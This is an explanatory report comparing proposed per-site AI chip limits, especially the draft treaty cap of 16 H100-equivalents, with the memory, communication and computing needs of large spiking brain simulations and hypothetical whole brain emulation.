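# Limits on AI chips per site compared with the computers that large brain simulations need

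## How chip limits and brain simulations are measured

AI chips are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Several proposals to halt or slow the development of advanced AI would limit how much of this computing capacity one site may hold. Some would apply the limit to every site, and others only to unmonitored sites. Whole brain emulation, also known as mind uploading, is a hypothetical technology in which a computer model would reproduce a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Cortex-scale brain simulations have so far run only on some of the world's largest computers, so a limit intended for AI training might also rule out emulation.

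According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, think that humanity, at its current level of cognitive ability, should not try to align advanced AI. They would rather see people enhance human cognition first, for example through uploading. MIRI also hopes for worldwide coordination to prevent the creation of powerful AI. Whether a cap on chips could help prevent powerful AI and still allow uploading depends on figures from two fields that measure different things.

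### From FLOP to H100-equivalents

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total number of additions and multiplications a computer performs. FLOP/s is the number it can perform each second. Rules about training runs usually set a limit in FLOP because they are concerned with how much arithmetic went into a model. Rules about sites set a limit in FLOP/s because a chip has a speed but no fixed total. A chip that sustains 990 trillion FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and it can reach any larger total given enough time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, would therefore cap the speed of unmonitored hardware to make a forbidden training run infeasibly slow.

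Their unit of speed is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre chip. They fix it at 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP comes from US export law, where it helps to decide which chips need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula that the draft treaty borrows:

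TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate is the calculation D = A × B + C, the elementary step of matrix multiplication. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count that step as two operations on their datasheets. An H100 performs 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Many chips run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that difference. In the Bureau's example, a chip scores 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. Only speeds on dense matrices count, which excludes the higher figures that manufacturers advertise for matrices with many zeros.

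Google rates its TPU v6e at 918 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. Datasheet figures already include the factor of 2, so the chip's TPP is 918 × 16 = 14,688. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,840 gives 0.93 H100-equivalents. Thirty-two of these chips come to about 30 H100-equivalents, which is why Scher and colleagues list a group of 32 among the clusters that would exceed their limit of 16 for unmonitored hardware. NVIDIA's older A100, used in several brain simulations, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s on dense matrices, which gives a TPP of 4,992, or 0.32 H100-equivalents.

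This rating does not include a chip's memory capacity or how fast it communicates with neighbouring chips. Scher and colleagues write that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, are important in AI training but matter less overall than operations per second. That is a reasonable simplification for training. For brain simulation, however, such properties matter more than operations per second, at least with the neuron models that the largest simulations use.

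### Simulation, emulation and the choice of neuron

Neurons signal to each other with spikes, brief electrical pulses that pass between cells across junctions called synapses. A computer model of a spiking network needs equations for each neuron, and a target, a strength (the weight) and a transmission delay for each synapse. How closely the model must follow a real brain depends on its purpose.

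*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches its target's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would recall the memory if the person would, or report that there was none.

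By this standard the large spiking networks are simulations. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical example, a benchmark that models the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Its builders took the connection probabilities from experiments on rats and cats, and the software picks the individual pairs of neurons at random. The resulting wiring is statistically similar to that of cortex but does not reproduce the wiring of any real animal.

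Zanichelli and colleagues also list what a model needs to be a candidate for emulation. Their "minimal brain emulation" must have a complete and verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave), neurons divided into compartments, and a time resolution of microseconds or finer. A model that meets these requirements may still be inaccurate. Nobody has the data to meet them for a human brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the resolution of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and annotators have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

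The requirement to model neurons in compartments has the largest effect on how much computing a simulation needs. A point neuron has no spatial shape. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a single equation tracks the cell's voltage, which rises with incoming spikes and leaks away between them. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and ion currents, so that its branches can do some computing of their own. The computing needed grows with the number of pieces, and researchers disagree widely about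 how many to use. Some models use thousands, while two to five may be enough for many purposes, and only experiments can settle how many an emulation needs.

### What happens in one time step

A spiking simulation advances in short steps, often 0.1 milliseconds of biological time each. Schöfmann and colleagues divide the work into four phases, which repeat until the simulation ends.

1. **Update.** Each machine, or each core within a machine, advances the equations of its own neurons and notes which of them crossed the threshold.
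2. **Collocate.** It packs the identity numbers of the neurons that fired into a buffer ready for sending.
3. **Communicate.** The machines exchange their buffers.
4. **Deliver.** Each machine looks up the synapses that the firing neurons have on its own cells. It adds each weight to the target neuron's input, in a slot for the future step at which the spike should arrive.

A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike across one synapse. In the benchmark network, the average neuron fires 3.2 times per second and has 3,880 outgoing synapses. A step of 0.1 milliseconds therefore contains about 25 spikes across the network, which cause about 96,000 synaptic events. The total is a little under one billion events per second, which agrees with the rough figure in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) for a patch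 of cortex of that size.

The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, which is the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. A factor of 1 is real time, 10 is ten times slower and 0.1 is ten times faster. When Golosio and colleagues ran a model of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex on 32 older NVIDIA chips, each simulated second took about 15 seconds to compute, a factor of about 15. Some authors report the inverse as a "speedup", so higher is better. The factor normally excludes the time to build the network, which was nearly a minute for the macaque model. Schöfmann and colleagues also exclude the time to copy spikes out of the chips, which an emulation would have to do in order to speak or move.

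### Why arithmetic is seldom the limit

Updating the benchmark's 77,000 neurons in real time takes about 3 billion FLOP/s, at 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond. The synaptic events take roughly another billion, at one addition each. The total is about four millionths of an H100's rating. Yet Schöfmann and colleagues needed four accelerator chips from the British firm Graphcore to fit the network in the chips' built-in memory. Of the four phases, updating the neurons took the least time and delivering the spikes took the most.

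Capacity is the plainest of the memory problems. Golosio and colleagues fitted 2.53 billion synapses on an A100 with 64 gigabytes of memory, which works out at about 25 bytes per synapse. For a human brain a common round number is 100 trillion synapses:

100 trillion synapses × 25 bytes = 2.5 petabytes

2.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per H100 = 31,250 H100s

The figure of 25 bytes per synapse is an upper bound, because the same memory also held the neurons and the tables for routing spikes, and the group also ran the network at one and a half times that density. Schöfmann and colleagues use 7 bytes for the synapse itself: four for the weight, one for the delay and two for the target. At that size, the 100 trillion synapses would still fill the memory of 8,750 H100s, before counting any lookup tables. A machine built purely for its memory would therefore be rated at thousands or tens of thousands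 of H100-equivalents. Most of that computing capacity would sit idle, but a site cap in H100-equivalents would count all of it.

Simulating a mouse brain, which is smaller, also requires more chips for memory than for arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (100 trillion FLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A tenth of one H100's computing capacity would cover the arithmetic, but holding the data would take the memory of 13 to 25 H100s.

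Software can recompute each connection from a random seed whenever a spike uses it, instead of storing it in memory. Such connections are called regenerated synapses. This method works for networks with random and unchanging wiring. An emulation could hardly use it, because no seed generates a particular person's wiring, and because the changes that learning makes to synapses must be stored.

Memory also limits speed. In AI training, a chip fetches large blocks of neighbouring numbers and uses each number many times before it needs the next block. In a brain simulation, a spike arrives as the identity number of the neuron that sent it. The chip has to find that neuron's synapses, read each one, and add its weight to a different place in memory, so each read supports only one addition. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. At 7 bytes per synapse, that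 allows at most 480 billion synaptic events per second, which would use about one two-thousandth of the chip's rated arithmetic. Even this assumes that the synapses are stored in exactly the order the chip reads them, which is seldom true. In a large network spread over many machines, a neuron has few targets on any one machine, so the reads jump around in memory and the processor spends most of its time waiting. Graphcore's chips reduce the wait by placing a small, fast memory next to every core, but they still do the additions one at a time because the addresses depend on which neurons fired.

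A spike cannot affect its target sooner than the shortest synaptic delay in the network, so each machine can simulate at most that much time before it must exchange spikes with the others. In the benchmark, the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, so the machines must exchange spikes 10,000 times per simulated second. To keep up with real time, they must complete all four phases within 100 microseconds. If the shortest delay between machines were 1 millisecond, 1,000 exchanges per simulated second would be enough.

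Adding hardware does not lengthen those 100 microseconds. Doubling the Graphcore system from four chips to eight cut its best speed by almost a third, even though each core then had half as many neurons and synapses to simulate. Uneven workloads also slow the simulation, because every core has to wait for the slowest. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that a thread (one of six parallel streams of work on each core) handles an average of 2.7 synaptic events per step, while the busiest thread handles 5 to 14 times as many, depending on how the synapses are distributed.

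All of this holds for point neurons. Golosio and colleagues say communication between machines is the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons, and contrast these with multi-compartment models, where the computer must solve many equations inside every cell. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 compartments and each needs 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. The neuron then needs a billion FLOP/s, and one H100 at its full rating could run 990,000 of them in real time. Its memory, at 3,880 synapses per neuron and 25 bytes per synapse, would hold about 820,000, not counting the memory the compartments need. At that level of detail, the arithmetic and memory limits are roughly equal. No simulator comes near a chip's full rating, so arithmetic would probably start to limit the simulation well below 1,000 compartments. With two to five compartments, memory and message delay would still limit it before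 arithmetic did.

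## The proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues released in November 2025 would limit each unmonitored site to 16 H100-equivalents. By the estimates above, storing the synapses of a human brain would take the memory of at least 8,750 H100s, about 550 times that limit. Under the treaty, therefore, nobody could run a human brain emulation at an unmonitored site. The rules for monitored sites would determine whether anybody could run one there.

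### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The treaty applies the cap through a definition in Article II. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP (16 × 15,840). Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
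- they are networked to perform workloads together.

Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so ordinary broadband would not turn two households' computers into a cluster. The last condition, that the chips are working on the same job, has no minimum speed, so a group that spread one brain simulation over several hundred small sites would still be operating a covered cluster. Article V also forbids states from breaking up clusters to get under the limit.

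Scher and colleagues' examples of covered clusters include a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 (a cabinet of 72 linked chips), three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, and "every supercomputer". The last example matters most for brain simulation because the largest simulations have run on supercomputers, some built without any AI chips. Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they based the limit on total capacity. Inspectors must monitor any machine that exceeds the threshold if its owner could configure it to train or run AI.

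The wording leaves out clusters of exactly 16 H100s, the number in two eight-chip servers, which are a common purchase. The definition covers clusters "greater than 16", and Article V exempts those with "less than 16". The paper's calculations treat 16 as allowed.

### How the authors arrived at 16

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents follows from the treaty's limits on training. Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller runs freely. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

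Scher and colleagues then ask how long 16 H100s would take to reach each threshold. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, for which an H100 is rated at 1,980 trillion operations per second, and achieve half that speed (50% utilisation). They describe these assumptions as realistic but optimistic.

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 = 1.584 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 ÷ (1.584 × 10^16) = 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

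10^24 ÷ (1.584 × 10^16) = 63.1 million seconds, or 2 years

The owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might detect it. Developers could not lower their operation count by switching to 8-bit numbers, because the treaty counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

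An appendix to the draft repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and gives a date by which authorities should have registered each size.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
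| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The limit is also meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. Nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old gaming consoles. Universities are closer to it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, from May 2026, 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab, so a neuroscience department with a somewhat larger cluster would have to declare it.

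The main argument against a lower limit is that it would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They acknowledge that a limit of 16 will be challenging and say they chose it partly because lower limits would be even less feasible. MIRI writes in its post on the thresholds that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The difficulty also affects the timetable. Article V gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

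Even so, the paper says that the limit might have to fall, for example to 8. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest eight in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, in an answer headed *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they defend making it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs". They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people lose the chance to work on interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies. They see no good reason to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

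Eight H100s would need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. An earlier version of the treaty on the same website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, already sets the limit at 16. According to a footnote there, this is twice the limit the book described as clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time.

Under the treaty, the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and set technical definitions, could lower the cap immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

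### The dispute over whether 16 is too low

A commenter on MIRI's announcement of the treaty thought the limit was far too strict. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Taking an H100's 16-bit speed as roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, and again assuming 50% utilisation, the commenter calculated how long 16 of them would need to repeat such a run:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or 1,981 years

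The commenter saw room for a higher limit because existing models had not caused a catastrophe. If the goal is for an unmonitored site to need about 50 years to match a frontier model, and algorithms become ten times more efficient in that time, the limit could be about 64 H100s. Sixteen H100s also have only 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little for a frontier training run.

One of the treaty's authors replied that 8-bit training would roughly halve the time, to about 1,000 years, but that they disagreed mainly because they had chosen different targets. The treaty is meant to stop runs of 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 the size of the run the commenter considered. If the aim were only to make a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP take two years, the limit could be 8,000 H100s by the same arithmetic.

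The choice between those targets depends on how much training is dangerous, which MIRI concedes nobody knows. It recommends a threshold below the current frontier because the dangerous level could be close and crossing it could be catastrophic. Another commenter worried that the limit might be too loose, since superintelligence might need as little as 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 could perform that much computation in about 28 hours, so no government could enforce a chip limit strict enough to prevent it.

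MIRI's better argument is that a fixed limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI reports that more recent data suggest a much faster fall. Even at a factor of three, better algorithms would use up the commenter's tenfold allowance in about two years. Within six years, they would cut the 1,000 years to two years.

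To keep giving the same protection, the cap would have to shrink at the same rate. Sixteen H100-equivalents would become about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and possibly infeasible. Sudden advances would make this problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

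For this reason, the proposal combines the cap with Article VIII's restrictions on research, which cover more efficient training methods. The case for 16 depends heavily on how well those restrictions would work. A cap of 16 would soon be too high if they failed, but 64 H100s would be safe for decades if they worked and the danger began only at the scale of the largest training runs of 2025.

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich who builds on the MIRI draft, agrees that limiting computing power is not enough. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a limit below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. Finke also envisages such a treaty loosening through gradual increases in the training limit, each tied to a condition the signatories have agreed on. A brain emulation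 project that is decades from having the data it needs might therefore face a very different cap from the one in the draft.

### What a larger site could do

The draft allows clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, but Article V requires a state to ensure that they are in facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body and open to inspectors. It sets no maximum size for a declared facility. MIRI's announcement, *New Report*, describes the cap as a limit on chips "in any one unmonitored facility".

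Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Monitoring would ensure that they engage only in what Scher and colleagues call "non-AI activities or permitted AI activities like running old models". A simulation of randomly wired cortex performs no task, so it would naturally count as a non-AI activity. Scher and colleagues expect some covered clusters to have nothing to do with AI. Under Article VII, inspectors would also have to adapt their methods to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is.

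Small research groups would face more disruption. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into larger shared facilities and use them remotely. The authors do not consider this very burdensome, since researchers already rent computing this way. States would also have to try to keep AI chips apart from other computer hardware, although the authors say this is not strictly necessary. Separation would be awkward for supercomputers that combine the two.

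Other provisions could hamper a large simulation even at a declared site. The most direct is the fourth paragraph of Article VII, which would let the Coalition Technical Body restrict:

- the bandwidth and delay between chips, or between the chips and the data-centre network;
- the rate of arithmetic or the memory bandwidth of the chips;
- the numerical precision of their operations.

These restrictions are meant to separate permitted uses from prohibited ones. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster links between chips than running a finished one does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that let a site run old models but not train new ones. The same cables could cripple a spiking simulation, which depends on fast memory and quick exchanges between machines. But the restrictions are optional, and inspectors would have little reason to impose them if they were satisfied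 that a site was running only simulations.

A limit on precision might even help such a site. The limit's stated purpose is to distinguish AI from other workloads, and AI training relies on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The Graphcore simulation in the previous section stored each synaptic weight in 32 bits. A rule that allowed only arithmetic of 32 bits or more would severely slow AI training but leave such simulations largely unaffected.

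Under the harsher third paragraph of Article VII, the operator must power off a site's hardware if the Coalition Technical Body decides that it cannot get sufficient assurance about what the hardware is doing, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. The operator could therefore lose the use of its hardware if inspectors could not tell an unfamiliar program from prohibited AI work. Randomly wired networks should be fairly easy to check, because their builders publish software that anybody can rerun. An emulation built from one person's brain data would be harder to check. It could also raise an ethical problem, because inspectors may rerun declared workloads to confirm that an operator described them truthfully, and rerunning an emulation would mean running that person's mind a second time.

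Articles VI and VIII would affect the supply of hardware. Under Article VI, factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and the Executive Council may limit the world's annual production. Scher and colleagues intend such a limit to allow the replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The earlier online version had no annual limit. A project that needed 10,000 or more H100s would have to compete for a restricted supply and get the Coalition Technical Body's approval for each transfer of chips.

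Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. Over several decades, this provision may affect emulation more than any of the others. A machine too expensive to build with today's chips would stay too expensive while the restriction lasted, unless it could use another kind of hardware.

### Whether a working emulation would count as AI

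Under Article II, a computer system counts as artificial intelligence if it learns from experience or if its tasks call for thinking, planning, learning or action "in physical, social or cyber domains". The definition does not depend on how a system works or where its design came from. A working emulation of a human brain would think, plan and learn, so it would meet the definition. The large spiking simulations run so far would probably not.

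Scher and colleagues adapted this wording from a US Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and they say it may be too broad because it might cover spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a treaty that applied only to machine learning might encourage developers to look for a different route to superintelligence. A narrower definition that excluded spellcheckers would therefore probably still cover emulations.

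If an emulation is an AI, the limits on training apply to it. The proposal defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Researchers who adjusted an emulation's synaptic strengths until its activity matched recordings from the original brain would be conducting a training run. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an official whitelist.

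It is less clear whether the emulation's own learning, as its synapses change from day to day, would also count as training. If so, an emulation running at 990 quadrillion FLOP/s, the working rate of 1,000 H100s in the table above, would cross the 10^24 limit after 12 days. States would then have to presume that its operators were trying to build superintelligence, unless the Coalition Technical Body had authorised the work.

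Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. These exceptions can allow training above 10^24 FLOP. Either the United States or China could veto an exception, so an emulation project that needed one could proceed only if neither government objected.

Nobody seems to have written these provisions with brain emulation in mind. The treaty's articles on definitions, training, chips and research do not mention emulation or uploading, and neither do the corresponding articles of the earlier online version. MIRI's announcement, its post on the thresholds and its 2026 summary do not discuss the subject either.

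The draft treaty's closest reference to brain emulation is in the notes on Article VIII. Scher and colleagues list connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, and brain-inspired AI among the fields that the treaty might later restrict if research in them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Connectomics would supply the wiring diagram that any emulation needs. The earlier version, on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, was stricter. It restricted all research into AI paradigms "beyond machine learning", whether or not the research seemed dangerous. The later draft restricts only work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery.

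This silence probably doesn't signal opposition, since Yudkowsky and Soares support uploading. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an answer about brain-computer interfaces on the book's website, they write that humanity should be augmenting humans because smarter people might help find a way out of the danger. Soares also gave feedback on the draft treaty. The treaty could protect emulation research without changing the limit of 16 by adding it to the exceptions in Article IV and exempting approved projects from the restrictions in Article VII.

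## Higher ceilings, and how low one must be to stop frontier training

Other published limits on AI hardware are much higher than the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose, ranging from about 100 to about 101,000. Most would allow a site of any size, but the owner of a site above the limit would need a licence or regular permission, or would only have to report it. Whether such a limit stops a training run depends on the rules for sites above it and on how much a site just below it can do unsupervised.

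### Licences, permissions and reports

*A Narrow Path* is a plan by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its first phase consists of national laws and institutions intended to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* gives figures for the United States. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Cloud providers and data centres would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 101 H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. ControlAI does not specify the precision, and at 8-bit speed about 50 H100s would reach the threshold.

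A licensed data centre could be any size. Its operator would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. To stop a licensed site from training a superintelligence, ControlAI relies on separate bans on what AI systems may do. For example, no system would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems. These bans would apply to models of every size, and a board of experts could order the shutdown of any dangerous model.

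In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls for hard caps on the computing used to train an AI and on the speed at which it runs. A worked example in the *Appendixes* sets them at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for operation. No licence could lift the caps, and governments would prohibit any model above either one until they agreed internationally to raise it.

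The operating cap equals about 101,000 H100-equivalents, but it applies to one AI rather than one building, so a data centre could exceed it by running many independent models. Keep the Future Human proposes a lower threshold for hardware of 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,010 H100-equivalents. Chips in a fast-linked cluster of that size would regularly need permission from a remote "governor", who would also receive data on how the owner was using them. The governor could grant small amounts of time or computation and require a new request when each ran out. Keep the Future Human notes that manufacturers could also cap the size of a cluster in the hardware itself, by building chips that connect only to others on an approved list.

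Aguirre also counts training more broadly than most developers do, including data preparation and any later fine-tuning in the total. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. A developer therefore could not stay under 10^27 FLOP by dividing the work into stages. Trial models that people examine and discard do not count.

A separate draft treaty would set a global cap on the computing used to develop an AI system, but no limit per site. States would prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP, a figure MIRI's researchers later chose too, and regulate those above 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 12 days. States would also have to declare large concentrations of advanced chips, but the treaty does not define "large". The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers train mostly with numbers of fewer than 32 bits,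 so on a literal reading the cap would not count most of the arithmetic in a modern training run.

Only one of these limits, a reporting rule, has ever had legal force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Developers also had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others. About 101,000 H100s would reach the cluster threshold at their 16-bit speed. The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations" but did not specify their bit length, so 50,500 H100s would arguably have reached it at their 8-bit speed.

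The order did not ban building or using such a cluster. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

### Two bills from 2026

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214; U.S. Senate, 2026), which would restrict sites by their power supply. The bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 4214*, the halt would apply to new sites and expansions above 20 megawatts if they supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid or immersion cooling.

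The number of H100-equivalents that 20 megawatts can run depends on the chips. An H100 and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, and cooling raises that to roughly 1.4, so 20 megawatts would run about 14,000 H100s. NVIDIA's newer GB200 cabinets do more arithmetic for the same electricity, so a site filled with them would reach about 25,000 H100-equivalents. A 20-megawatt limit would therefore loosen with each generation of chips, unlike a limit set in H100-equivalents.

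In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence by capability rather than number of chips. The bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could be easily modified to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A working emulation might meet the first test even on a small machine, and a huge cluster doing something else would meet neither test. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

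| Source of the limit | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Rule above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Owner must declare the site and accept monitoring | Proposal |
| ControlAI | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | Operator needs a licence | Proposal |
| Keep the Future Human, clusters | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,010 | Chips need regular remote permission | Proposal |
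| S. 4214 | 20 megawatts | 14,000 to 25,000 | No new sites or expansions | Bill sent to committee |
| Keep the Future Human, any one AI | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | Prohibited | Proposal |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations/s | 101,000 | Owner must report | Revoked |

### From a training run to a number of chips

The number of chips that would finish a training run in a given time is:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × utilisation × FLOP/s per chip)

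On the assumptions behind the limit of 16, 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP over one year needs:

10^24 ÷ (31.6 million × 0.5 × 1,980 trillion) = 32 H100s

Using 8-bit numbers doubles a site's speed and imperfect utilisation halves it, so on these assumptions the site works at its 16-bit rating. Each H100-equivalent then performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP a year. The table gives the number of H100-equivalents needed for larger and longer runs.

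| Size of run | 100 days | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 117 | 32 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,170 | 320 | 160 | 64 | 32 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,700 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 640 | 320 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 117,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 6,400 | 3,200 |

For a run to take longer than the time at the top of a column, the cap has to be below the number in that column. A cap just under 3,200 chips would make a run of 10^26 FLOP take more than a year, but a developer willing to wait ten years could finish it with 320.

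The assumptions about the chips matter less than the choice of training run, which accounts for the factor of 1,000 between the top and bottom rows of the table. A developer using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would need two and a half times as many chips, so a regulator could set the cap that much higher. Newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as with 8-bit ones. If developers could do all their training with 4-bit numbers at the same utilisation, every figure in the table would halve.

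How long a developer would be willing to wait is harder to estimate. Suppose it has a fixed number of chips and wants the best possible model by a certain date. An early start gives it more computing time, but a later one gives it better algorithms. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, and the developer cannot change methods during the run, then a run that starts after t years and ends at a deadline of D years is worth:

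3^t × (D − t)

This is greatest when D − t = 1 ÷ ln 3, or 0.91 years. The best plan is therefore to wait and train only for the last 11 months before the deadline, however distant it is. With five years available, that run would be worth about 16 times as much as one that started immediately and ran for all five years. While algorithms keep improving at this rate, the one-year column is probably the most relevant.

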